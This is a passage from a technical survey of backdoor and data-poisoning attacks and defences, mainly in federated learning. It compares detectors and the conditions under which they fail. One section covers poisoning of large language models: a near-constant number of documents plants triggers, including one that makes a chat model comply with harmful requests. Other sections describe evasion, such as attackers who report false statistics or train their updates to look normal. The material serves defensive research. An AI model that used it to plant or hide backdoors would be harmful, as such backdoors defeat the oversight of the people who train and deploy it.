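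Other methods use weights from the whole network. Divide-and-conquer (DnC), a 2021 defence against attacks that lower a model's accuracy, applies Tran and colleagues' score to clients. The server picks some coordinates of the updates at random, centres their values, finds the top singular direction, and drops the clients with the largest squared projections onto it. It can repeat this with other random coordinates and average only the updates from clients it never dropped.

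Sampling weights makes the calculation feasible for a model with millions of them, but it discards some of the separation between malicious and honest clients. If that separation is spread evenly over 11 million weights, a sample of 10,000 keeps only 0.09 percent of its squared length.

### Updates that are hard to reconstruct

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning*, also sample coordinates at random, but compare them with a learned description of normal training. The server first trains the same kind of model on public data and records its weights after each step. It then uses these records to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a short list of numbers (here 100) and tries to rebuild the input from them. The autoencoder makes larger errors on inputs unlike those it was trained on, so the server rejects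 every client whose reconstruction error is above the average for the round.

They call this spectral anomaly detection, but it uses different directions from a spectral signature. A linear autoencoder keeps the directions in which normal data vary most, and its error measures what lies in the remaining directions. In the earlier example, clean samples had variances of 25 and 0.25 along the two axes, and the poison lay 4 units away along the second. An autoencoder that keeps only the first axis has an average squared error of 0.25 for clean samples and 16.25 for poisoned ones, so it detects the poison that the top direction missed, without whitening. However, the server needs clean data to learn which directions are normal, and a linear autoencoder would miss poison that lay along the first axis.

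Li and colleagues tested backdoors with 100 clients per round, 20 or 30 of them malicious. The F1 score for detecting them was 1.00 on one set of handwritten digits, 0.93 on tweets in which the trigger was the phrase "I ate a sandwich", and 0.87 on handwriting divided by writer.

The method did much worse in later tests. In *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2025) measured F1 scores of 0.80 on digits, 0.65 on CIFAR-10 and 0.15 on news articles, even when the clients had similar data. When 40 percent of clients were malicious and CIFAR-10 data differed between clients, the backdoor still worked 56.4 percent of the time.

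The threshold is part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues point out that in a round without attackers, a rule that rejects every client whose error is above the average rejects nearly half the clients. The rule can also miss attackers. Suppose that 45 honest clients have errors near 1 and five malicious ones have errors of 2. The average is 1.1, so the server rejects all five. But if one of the five sends an update with an error of 100 instead, the average rises to about 3, and the other four pass.

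### Running every client's model on the same inputs

Wang and colleagues run one model on many clients' data. A server that receives each client's trained model can instead run all the models on the same set of inputs. The server then computes the activations itself, so no client can misreport them.

The signal is less direct, however. A poisoned client's own images contain the trigger, and the backbone reacts to it. The server doesn't have the trigger, so it has to detect how training on poisoned images changed the model's response to other inputs.

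*FedNIA* (Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif, 2025) describes this side effect with a first-order approximation. If training changes the weights by a small vector u, the average response to the test inputs changes by about Ju, where J is the table of rates at which each activation changes with each weight. The method therefore also measures the update, but gives more importance to weights that affect the response to those inputs.

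The choice of inputs can matter a great deal. Suppose the trigger is a white square in a corner where the pixels of ordinary digits are black, with value 0. A first-layer weight attached to one of these pixels is multiplied by 0, so changing the weight doesn't affect the response to an ordinary digit. This part of the backdoor therefore wouldn't show up with ordinary images, but it could with random noise, whose corner pixels aren't 0.

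#### Clean images

In *FedCAM* (2024), Bellafqira, Coatrieux and colleagues proposed probing the clients' models with 100 labelled test images. Before federated training begins, the server trains a model on these images and saves a copy after each pass through them. The server then trains an autoencoder on the saved copies' activations, giving it each image's label so that it can learn what is normal for each class.

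In each round, the server runs every client's model on the 100 images and records the activations at the second-to-last layer. It subtracts the geometric median over the clients from these activations, which removes the changes that most clients share. It then rejects clients whose reconstruction error is above average.

In the backdoor tests, malicious clients added a white square to images of 8s and labelled them "3". With 10 or 30 percent of clients malicious, the shared model reached about 90 percent accuracy, close to the result without an attack, and the backdoor failed from the start. But Bellafqira and colleagues tested only a small three-layer network on handwritten digits divided evenly among clients.

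Zhang and colleagues use the models' output vectors instead of hidden activations. The server takes 100 test images from each class and computes the cosine distance between the outputs for every pair of images. With ten classes, that gives 499,500 distances per client, which show which images the client's model treats as alike. The distance between two clients is 1 minus the correlation between their lists of distances. Two models can arrange their output vectors quite differently and still produce similar lists, because rotating all the vectors leaves the distances unchanged.

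The server next computes each client's local outlier factor, which compares how sparsely other clients surround it with how sparsely they surround its nearest neighbours. A typical client scores about 1, and the server rejects those above 1.5. It then repeats the process on the remaining clients, because malicious clients that are close together can initially hide one another. If the remaining clients still differ more than expected, the server lowers the threshold.

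Across three image datasets and two text datasets, with 0 to 40 percent of clients malicious, the average F1 score was 0.98 when clients had similar data and 0.97 when their data differed. With 40 percent malicious, the attack success rate was at most 4.9 percent. These results are strong, but each test had only ten clients, and the differences between their data were fairly mild. The method also relies on early rounds being free of attacks, because it uses them to set one of its limits.

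#### Random noise

A server may have no suitable test images, for example when the clients are hospitals with private scans. Hallaji and colleagues therefore use 100 random noise inputs. The server runs the current shared model on the noise, averages the activations in every layer, and trains an autoencoder to reconstruct these averages. It then computes the same averages for each client's model and rejects clients whose reconstruction error exceeds the mean by more than two standard deviations.

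They tested their method with 50 clients holding different data over 500 rounds, on two datasets of handwriting or clothing images and on CIFAR-10. It ranked first against backdoors, but its lead over the geometric median of updates, which had failed badly in Wang and colleagues' longer experiments, wasn't statistically significant.

The threshold also has a limit that the tests could not reveal, because at most 20 percent of their clients were malicious. Hallaji and colleagues justify the threshold with Cantelli's inequality, by which at most 1/(1 + λ²) of any distribution lies λ or more standard deviations above its mean. With λ = 2, the server can therefore never reject more than a fifth of the clients in a round, however obvious the attackers are. If 30 percent are malicious, at least a third of the attackers get through in every round.

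Lowering λ to 1 raises the limit to half of the clients, but in their tests this caused many more false alarms.

### Clients that are too alike

Malicious clients all try to connect one trigger with one class, whereas honest clients learn from whatever data they have. Malicious clients might therefore resemble one another more than honest clients do. FoolsGold, an earlier defence, gives less weight to clients whose updates stay similar over many rounds. Two recent defences combine this use of similarity with principal components or activations.

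*STAR-FL* (Tabassum and Wu, 2026) reduces each client's update to the output layer to two principal components. It then divides the clients into two clusters with k-means and computes the average cosine similarity within each. The server treats the cluster with the higher average as malicious, even if it is the larger one.

A second check compares each client's update with a running average of its earlier ones. In most of the tests, attackers poison their data only every third round, so the direction of their updates changes from round to round. Finally, for each weight, the server adds up the signs of the remaining updates. If too few clients agree on the direction, the server moves the weight the opposite way.

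With 20 clients, 30 percent of them malicious, attack success fell from 77.5 to 4.1 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 100 to 3.6 percent on photographs of clothing. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 also fell, from 78.1 to 72.6 percent.

It's hard to tell how much the similarity signal contributed. In a separate test with 10 percent malicious clients, Tabassum and Wu used parts of the defence on their own:

| Parts used on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | Attack success |
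|---|---|---|
| Clusters only | 78.2% | 4.6% |
| History only | 78.3% | 6.5% |
| Sign rule only | 75.3% | 4.7% |
| All three | 74.6% | 3.2% |

The sign rule did about as well as the clusters without looking for similar clients. The paper gives no result for an undefended model at this share of malicious clients. The attack may have been weak even without a defense, since there were two attackers, each taking part in about half the rounds and usually poisoning every third one.

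*Defending the Edge* looks for too little variation inside each client's model as well as too much similarity between models. Its method, FeRA, works as follows:

1. The server runs the shared model and each client's model on 64 images and takes the activations at the second-to-last layer.
2. For each client, it subtracts the shared model's activations from the client's. This gives one vector of changes per image.
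3. It computes the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of these vectors and their total length, and combines the two into one score.
4. It measures how closely the client's weights align with those of the shared model and with those of the most similar other client.
5. It flags a client if its variation and its alignment with the shared model are both in the lower half, while its similarity to another client is above the 60th percentile.
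6. It also flags a client whose largest eigenvalue is far above the median.

The server multiplies a flagged client's update by 0.1 instead of discarding it. This limits the damage from false alarms, which the rule in step 5 is bound to produce. If the three rankings were unrelated, the rule would flag 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 10 percent, of honest clients.

In the experiments that motivated FeRA, the five largest eigenvalues were on average 68 percent lower for malicious clients than for honest ones. The proposed explanation is that a reliable backdoor has to map every triggered image to the same small region of activation space, so training on it suppresses other variation.

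Across six attacks on CIFAR-10, FeRA reduced the average attack success rate from 92.8 percent without a defence to 2.2 percent, while accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. The 64 images don't have to resemble the clients' data. One of the attacks succeeded 1.4 percent of the time when the images came from CIFAR-10 and 3.6 percent when they came from CIFAR-100, which shows other kinds of objects.

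The choice of layers mattered more. Using a middle layer raised attack success to 10.6 percent, and combining early, middle and late layers raised it to 92.8 percent, about the same as with no defence. The paper suggests that the extra dimensions obscure the signal, much as squared length did for SPECTRE when only one direction contained poison.

The emphasis on similarity doesn't explain how FeRA stops a lone attacker. Step 5 describes a client that has moved away from the shared model along with another client, which fits two attackers working together. But in the main tests, the server drew ten clients per round from a pool of 100, which included ten malicious clients. About six out of ten rounds with any attacker had only one, so it had no partner to resemble. FeRA stopped the attacks anyway, and the variation score or chance matches with honest clients may account for much of that success.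 The experiments don't test the three conditions separately.

### Can poisoned clients be both outliers and too alike?

The two signals seem to contradict each other, but a group of clients can show both. Describe each client by 512 numbers, and suppose that honest clients vary around a common centre with variance 1 in every direction. Malicious clients vary less, with variance 0.25, around a centre 8 units away. The typical distances are then:

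| Between | Distance |
|---|---|
| Two honest clients | 32.0 |
| An honest and a malicious client | 26.5 |
| Two malicious clients | 16.0 |
| An honest client and the honest centre | 22.6 |
| A malicious client and the honest centre | 13.9 |

The malicious clients are closer than the honest ones both to each other and to the honest centre, so a defence that rejects distant clients would reject honest ones first. But along the line between the two groups' centres, the malicious clients are 8 standard deviations from the honest centre, so a method that finds this line can separate the two groups.

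Wang and colleagues' theorem covers this situation, since it requires poisoned clients to vary less than clean ones. The robust filter uses the distance between the centres of the two groups, while the similarity test uses the small spread of the poisoned clients. Only the similarity test would work if the centres coincided, and usually only the filter would work if poisoned clients varied as much as clean ones.

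The signals conflict when two methods make opposite assumptions about spread. Zhang and colleagues observed that honest models form a dense group with malicious ones scattered around it, while Tabassum and Wu observed the reverse for updates. Both tested on CIFAR-10 with data divided evenly among clients. A server that applied Tabassum and Wu's rule to clients like those Zhang and colleagues studied would reject the honest majority.

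Differences in the attacks may account for this. In Zhang and colleagues' image tests, attackers poisoned a fifth of their data and trained for ten passes while honest clients trained for five, which gave the attackers' models more time to drift apart. Tabassum and Wu's attackers altered every image of one class and trained for as long as everyone else, so they had more in common. One paper also compares outputs on clean images, while the other compares output-layer weights. The server's operator can't know in advance which kind of attacker to expect.

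FeRA's last step partly deals with this by also treating unusually high variation as suspicious. Anticipate, an attack that deliberately adds variation to its updates, succeeded 95.5 percent of the time against the test for low variation and similarity alone. Adding the test for high variation reduced that to 1.8 percent.

### What happens when honest clients differ

Differences between honest clients should make outliers harder to detect, because a given shift stands out less when the honest group is more spread out. The same differences should help methods that look for excess similarity, since two clients that still look alike are more suspicious.

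Some results in *Defending the Edge* fit this expectation. To create differences, researchers commonly draw each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter gives more uneven mixes when it is smaller. The table shows the success of one attack on CIFAR-10 as the mixes became more uneven:

| Defence | Parameter 0.7 | Parameter 0.5 | Parameter 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoolsGold (similarity) | 76.9% | 72.2% | 68.5% |
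| FLAME (outliers) | 9.3% | 11.8% | 14.7% |
| FLTrust (distance from a trusted update) | 7.2% | 8.7% | 10.4% |
| FeRA (both) | 1.9% | 1.4% | 1.7% |

FoolsGold improved as the clients' data diverged, while the two defences that look for unusual updates got worse. But FoolsGold was the weakest of the four defences throughout.

Tabassum and Wu found the opposite trend. With 30 percent of clients malicious, attack success on photographs of clothing was 3.6 percent for evenly divided data, 9.1 percent at a parameter of 1.0, and 20.1 percent at 0.5. They suggest that uneven data make malicious clients more diverse too, because these clients train on their own data as well as the poison. Honest clients can also resemble one another, as when two hospitals use the same scanner. To avoid rejecting honest clients in these tests, Tabassum and Wu had to let the number of clusters vary and drop a step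 that removed distant clients.

FeRA also has a limit. At a parameter of 0.1, the average success rate over eight attacks was 7.6 percent, and one attack reached 18.7 percent. At 0.2, the average was 1.9 percent.

### Compared with averages that clients report

The main advantage of examining updates or models is that the server checks the same object it adds to the shared model, so a client can't evade detection by sending a false report alongside a poisoned update. An attacker can still train the submitted model to look normal.

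The server also doesn't need to know the target class, except when it examines one class's row of the output layer. The disadvantage is that it often needs data of its own:

| What the server examines | Data it needs | Target class | Effect of differences between clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class averages that clients report | None | Needed, or a list of candidates | Attack success rises from 0.7% to 3.1% on EMNIST |
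| Reconstruction error of updates | A public dataset for the same task | Not needed | F1 falls from 0.65 to 0.61 on CIFAR-10 |
| Activations on labelled images | 100 test images | Not needed | Not tested |
| Distances between outputs for clean images | 100 test images per class | Not needed | F1 stays at about 0.95 on CIFAR-10 |
| Activations on random noise | None | Not needed | All attack tests used differing clients |
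| Similarity of output-layer updates | None | Not needed | Attack success rises from 3.6% to 20.1% on clothing |
| Variation and similarity of models | 64 images, which may show other objects | Not needed | Attack success rises from 1.5% to 7.6% on CIFAR-10 |

The last column gives only a rough idea of each method's sensitivity, since the experiments used different attacks, shares of malicious clients and degrees of difference.

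Having clients report average activations may protect privacy better, because their updates could stay under secure aggregation. All the other methods require the server to see each client's update or model. *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how much such a server could learn. In the update from a single example, only the output row for the true label moves towards the example's activation, so the server can easily identify the label. The server can then start from an arbitrary image and adjust it until it produces the same update, which often recovers the original image. This works best in early rounds and when a batch contains only one or two classes, as is common on phones.

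Hallaji and colleagues argue that a model's responses to noise reveal nothing extra about clients. They are probably right, but only because the server already has the complete model.

The reported success rates don't show which approach is better over a long training run. In FeRA's main tests, the model trained on clean data for 2,000 rounds, and then each attack ran for 100. Zhang and colleagues ran theirs for about ten rounds on images, and Tabassum and Wu for at most 100. These runs may be too short to reveal the backdoor leakage that Wang and colleagues found over 1,200 and 12,000 rounds.

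The length of the attack could change the results considerably. In FeRA's 100-round test on CIFAR-10, with 10 percent of clients malicious, a simple patch trigger succeeded 12.5 percent of the time against FLAME. In Wang and colleagues' 1,200-round test, with 15 percent malicious, a similar attack succeeded 93.3 percent of the time against the same defence. The tests also differed in other ways, so length may not explain the whole gap. None of the papers on these newer defences tests an attack of 1,200 rounds or compares its method with shadow learning or R-SPECTRE.

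## When do poisoned samples or clients fail to stand out?

Every method so far looks for a trace of the poison in activations, updates or models. That trace can be too faint to find or too similar to ordinary variation in the data. If the server relies on clients' reports, those reports may also be false.

### Poison that stays close to the clean samples

Spectral signatures, activation clustering, SCAn and SPECTRE all rely on latent separability, the assumption that poisoned and clean samples form distinct groups. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, tested these four detectors against six standard attacks on CIFAR-10. Each attack used 150 poisoned images, about 3 percent of the target class. The table shows the share of them that each detector removed, averaged over three runs:

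| Attack | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 98.0% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Faint image blended into the picture | 53.8% | 0% | 0% | 96.4% |
| Different trigger for each image (ISSBA) | 63.5% | 0% | 91.8% | 100% |
| Different trigger for each image (Dynamic) | 87.8% | 30.6% | 62.9% | 99.8% |
| Poisoned images with correct labels | 94.4% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 100% |
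| Trigger that works on one source class | 62.9% | 33.1% | 100% | 100% |

SPECTRE did best by a wide margin. It removed only 0.2 percent of the clean images, and attack success after retraining was at most 7.7 percent. Activation clustering mostly failed, which fits the earlier calculation that it needs a large share of poison or a very large separation. Its results near 33 percent may mean that it found nearly all the poison in one run and none in the other two.

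Spectral signatures missed about 55 poisoned images in each of two attacks. After retraining, the attack with a trigger for one source class still succeeded 96.4 percent of the time, while ISSBA succeeded 1.1 percent of the time. The number of missed images therefore poorly predicts how well an attack will work after retraining, as Le and colleagues also found for code models.

These results support latent separability for attacks that are not designed to avoid it. But none of the four detectors removed more than 13.3 percent of the poisoned images when the poisoning was designed to avoid separation.

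Even then, the poison didn't blend in completely. When Qi and colleagues fitted a linear boundary using the true list of poisoned images, they found a much smaller difference than usual between poisoned and clean images, but it hadn't disappeared. A defender doesn't have that list, but a better detector might find some of the difference without it. The poison also became easier to detect as the number of poisoned images grew towards 1,000, because the network then learned a strong response to the trigger anyway.

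Averaging could help the server here if honest clients are alike. Suppose poisoned samples lie only one standard deviation from the clean mean, too close to pick out one by one. By the earlier formula, a client whose ten target-class samples are all poisoned would still stand out by √10 (about 3.2) standard deviations. But if honest clients' true means vary as much as their individual samples do, the figure falls below 1. Wang and colleagues cite the work on avoiding separation but don't test their filter against such poison.

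### Triggers that never appear in the training data

A different kind of attack defeats spectral signatures even when poison makes up a large share of the class. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, studied correctly labeled poisoned images that look like ordinary members of the target class and don't visibly contain the trigger. The attacker shows the trigger, a small patch, only after training.

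The experiments used a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with its final layer retrained to distinguish two classes. Over ten random pairs of classes, the poisoned networks classified 98.2 percent of clean images correctly. Their accuracy on images from the source class with the patch was 43.7 percent, compared with 98.7 percent for networks trained without poison.

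They then ran spectral signatures on each target class, which contained 800 clean images and 100 poisoned ones. The defender knew which class was poisoned and removed the 135 images with the highest scores. This removed no poisoned images in eight of the ten pairs, and 8 and 55 poisoned images in the other two.

Removing 135 of the 900 images at random would have caught about 15 poisoned ones, so catching none in eight pairs can't be chance. The poisoned images must have been closer than most clean ones to the middle of the class along the top direction. In Wang and colleagues' counterexample, the poison likewise lies in the middle along the direction in which clean clients vary most.

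Freezing the hidden layers may also have mattered. Training normally amplifies the trigger in these layers, but frozen layers can't adapt to the poison. When Saha and colleagues retrained three layers in a related test, the attack weakened, but they don't report whether spectral signatures then worked better.

SPECTRE, a later method, might do better if the poison stands out in a direction of lower variance than the top one. It has caught nearly all correctly labelled poison in other tests, but in those the whole network learned from training images that contained the trigger. The same problem could arise in federated learning, since clients may jointly retrain only the last layer of a public model. The activations would then come from hidden layers that had never learned the trigger.

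### Too few poisoned samples

Tran and colleagues' lemma requires a squared separation of at least 6σ²/ε. If an attacker supplies a fixed number N of poisoned samples and the dataset grows to n samples, then ε = N/n, and the requirement becomes

|Δ|² ≥ 6σ²n/N.

By this measure, each additional clean sample makes the poison harder to find. That wouldn't matter if the attacker also needed more poison for a larger dataset. In SPECTRE's main tests on CIFAR-10, the attacks small enough to escape detection entirely were too small to work.

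Language models seem to be different. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack worked on every model, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, it didn't work.

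The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (word fragments), which made up 0.0035 percent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. If ε is set to these shares, the lemma would require a separation of about 410 standard deviations for the smallest model and 1,900 for the largest. In Tran and colleagues' experiments, 250 poisoned images were about 5 percent of a class, for which the lemma requires 11 standard deviations.

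The lemma overstates the separation needed, and robust whitening needs much less. In Wang and colleagues' theorem, the required separation grows only with the square root of log(1/α), so it would hardly differ between the smallest and largest models. But the theorem also needs on the order of d²/α³ samples. For d = 32 dimensions and a poisoned share α of 0.00016 percent, this is more than 10²⁰ samples, while the largest model's training text had 260 billion tokens.

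Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only if the requests contained a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to attack success.

They tested only simple backdoors and didn't check whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German. They call for defences that work even when the number of poisoned samples stays constant as datasets grow.

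These experiments trained all their models on one central dataset, so the results don't show what would happen in a federation. If a fixed number of poisoned clients were enough for the attack to succeed however many honest ones took part, the poisoned fraction α would shrink as the federation grew, and the filter would have a weaker signal to work with.

#### Models without classes

A language model's training data also isn't divided into classes. The model learns to predict the next token from many thousands of possibilities, and a backdoor that produces random gibberish doesn't favour any one of them. The defender could score all the documents together, as researchers do with code models, but would lose the advantage of searching within one class. Poison made up at least 1 percent of the data in Le and colleagues' tests on code, thousands of times its share of the training data for Souly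 and colleagues' largest model.

Some recent methods compare whole models instead. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compares the suspect model with a public model that the defender assumes is clean. The defender records both models' activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, which need no labels and almost certainly don't contain the trigger. The method assumes that a clean and sufficiently similar model is available, rather than that poison stands out within a class.

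*ToxScreen* (2026) argues that what the defender has to work with determines whether a backdoor in a language model is detectable at all, and criticises earlier defences for relying on knowledge that a real defender wouldn't have. It also found that some poisoned models gave unusual results on tests of truthfulness, and that models became easier to manipulate into ignoring their safety training. These side effects could serve as warning signs.

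### Triggers that look like natural features

Khaddaj and colleagues make a more basic objection, that a defender has no general way to tell a planted pattern from an unusual but genuine one. Robust statistics can identify outliers because it assumes something about the clean data, such as that they follow a normal distribution, but nobody has a comparable description of natural photographs.

A backdoor trigger can be a feature that also occurs naturally in the data. In one experiment, hats were added to some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and the labels were left unchanged. A network trained on these pictures became more likely to classify other things as cats when they wore hats. The hat is a trigger by the usual definition, but cats do sometimes wear hats in photographs, and a dataset could contain many such pictures without any attacker.

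Some triggers exist without any tampering. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ImageNet classifier label the whole picture "tennis ball", and deer antlers have a similar effect on CIFAR-10. A detector that flagged every such pattern would flag many of the features the network legitimately uses to recognise objects.

This is why Khaddaj and colleagues hold that every defence needs an assumption. They describe four common ones, each of which can fail:

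| Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean samples separate in activation space | The attacker designs the poison to avoid separation |
| The trigger has a known form, such as a small patch | The trigger is something else, such as a hat |
| Poisoned samples don't help the model classify clean ones | The poisoned samples have correct labels |
| Common features are enough for good accuracy | Accuracy depends on features that appear in only a few samples |

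This argument means that a high outlier score alone can't prove an attack, not that any of these assumptions usually fails. Qi and colleagues confirmed in tests that standard triggers do separate from clean samples. A person with access to the data could settle many cases by looking at the flagged images, since a 7 labelled "1" is plainly wrong, but a federated server has no access to its clients' images. If several clients' averages for the digit 1 lie far out in the same direction, those clients may hold poisoned 7s, or they may come from a region where people write 1 with a long upstroke.

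### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

As an alternative, Khaddaj and colleagues propose to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. A feature here is anything that an image either has or lacks, such as cat ears or a red square. Let g(k) be the model's average output on images with the feature when exactly k of its training images have it. The output is a measure of how strongly the model favours an image's given label, and the average covers only images left out of training. The strength of the feature is

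s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the improvement from one more training image with that feature. A few pictures of a rare breed of dog greatly improve the model's performance on that breed, so the breed is a strong feature. More pictures with grass in them change very little, so grass is a weak one.

The assumption follows from how a backdoor works. Without poisoned images, the model shouldn't give the attacker's label to triggered images, so g(0) is low. If the attack works, g is high once all p poisoned images are in the training set, so it must rise steeply somewhere between 0 and p. If a natural feature were stronger than the trigger, it would make a better backdoor, and Khaddaj and colleagues see no reason for a detector to flag the trigger instead.

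This reasoning shows that the trigger is strong at some value of k, but not necessarily at the one the defender measures. The assumption failed for this reason in one of the eight experiments. The defender measures strength by training networks on random halves of the data, and with 5 percent of the data poisoned, each half already contained enough poison to teach the backdoor fully. Adding another poisoned image changed nothing, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30 percent of the data instead solved the problem, but a defender who didn't know how much poison there was would have to guess what fraction to use.

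The method needs an estimate of how much each training image affects the model's output on every other image. Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 networks per experiment to get these estimates. Their algorithm then searches for groups of images that strongly reinforce one another, scores each image by how often it appears in such groups, and removes the highest-scoring 10 percent.

The table gives results for five of the eight experiments on CIFAR-10. It shows accuracy on images with the trigger, counting their true class as correct, so higher figures mean a better defence:

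| Labels of poisoned images | Poison in the dataset | No defence | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 1.5% | 19.9% | 31.0% | 20.2% | 85.1% |
| Wrong (another attack) | 1.5% | 49.6% | 78.2% | 45.3% | 84.1% |
| Wrong | 5% | 10.7% | 13.3% | not reported | 83.7% |
| Correct | 5% | 41.9% | 85.6% | 51.2% | 84.8% |
| Correct | 10% | 52.1% | 71.9% | 52.3% | 84.7% |

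The new method was the most consistent, though it lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. A competing method, which assumes that poison doesn't help with clean images, did slightly better in six of the eight experiments but fell to 71.3 percent in the one with 10 percent poison.

SPECTRE's results here are hard to reconcile with those of Qi and colleagues, who found that it removed at least 96.4 percent of the poison in every standard attack. The two teams used different networks, triggers and amounts of poison, and neither explains why the results differ. SPECTRE's success may depend more on such details than either set of tests suggests.

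A federated version of the strongest-feature method seems impractical. The server could leave out random groups of clients instead of random images, but each of the thousands of models would need a separate federated training run.

### False reports from clients

Wang and colleagues' filter relies on averages that the clients compute themselves, so a malicious client can defeat it by reporting a false average that looks normal. Neither robust whitening nor a better outlier score can prevent this, because that average isn't an outlier.

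Clients can also falsify the accuracies they report in the same way, which could make the server stop training the shadow model at the wrong time. Dropping the lowest accuracies protects against clients that honestly report poor results, but not against those that invent good ones.

Wang and colleagues suggest trusted hardware as a remedy but don't build or test it. The hardware would have to confirm that the average was computed from the training data, that the client used the current backbone, and that it left out none of its samples with the target label. Even then, the hardware would verify only the computation, not whether a picture labelled "1" really shows a 1, so the filter would still be needed to find clients that correctly process poisoned data.

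### More malicious clients during calibration

Wang and colleagues did test two ways in which attackers might adapt to the filter. In one, the attackers know when the server sets up its filter and concentrate their clients in those rounds. They control 30 percent of the participants on average over 150 rounds, with 50 clients in each round. During the 30 rounds in which the server looks for outliers, they control a larger share, a. To keep the same average, their share in the other 120 rounds has to fall to

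(5 × 0.3 − a)/4.

If a is 40 percent, for example, the later share is 27.5 percent. If a is 100 percent, it is 12.5 percent.

Attack success stayed below 5 percent while a was under 40 percent. It rose until a reached about 60 percent, then fell because too few malicious clients remained in the later rounds to exploit the damaged filter.

The protection may weaken at about that point because the filter can reject only a limited number of clients. If the server assumes a malicious share of 30 percent, it sets its threshold to reject 22 or 23 of the 50 clients. When a is 40 percent, 20 clients are malicious, and the filter can still reject them all. When a is 60 percent, 30 are malicious, so at least seven must pass. Malicious clients are then also the majority, so a robust estimator would be likely to treat their activations as normal.

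The result depends on limiting the attacker to an average of 30 percent of the places. An attacker who could hold 60 percent throughout wouldn't have to give up clients later, although no defence based on finding a minority could be expected to work then. The test also omits the opposite strategy, where attackers are scarce during calibration and numerous afterwards. The stored directions might then miss the poison, because the server chose them when little poison was present.

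### Clients trained to look normal

In the other test, malicious clients trained their models to perform the backdoor task and also to make poisoned samples resemble clean ones in activation space. Wang and colleagues varied how much weight the clients gave to looking normal:

| Malicious clients | No weight | Low weight | Medium weight | High weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
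| 25% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| 35% | 3.1% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| 45% | 5.0% | 6.4% | 7.0% | 3.7% |

Attack success never exceeded about 7 percent, and trying to look normal made little difference. If this test also used 299 triggered images, the increase from 5.0 to 7.0 percent is only six images. Giving the most weight to looking normal even reduced attack success when there were many malicious clients, perhaps because those clients then trained the model less on the trigger.

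The filter may have an advantage against this strategy because it measures every client's data with the shared backbone. A malicious client can make poisoned samples look normal in its own model, but the client can change the shared backbone only through its update, which the server combines with the other clients' updates. But the table gives only attack success, so early stopping might have kept the backdoor out even if the filter missed many of these clients.

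The test covers only handwritten digits divided evenly among similar clients. It leaves out photographs, clients with differing data and a rare target class, all of which made attacks more successful in the other experiments. Wang and colleagues also didn't combine the two strategies, or test clients that dilute their averages with clean images or report false averages.
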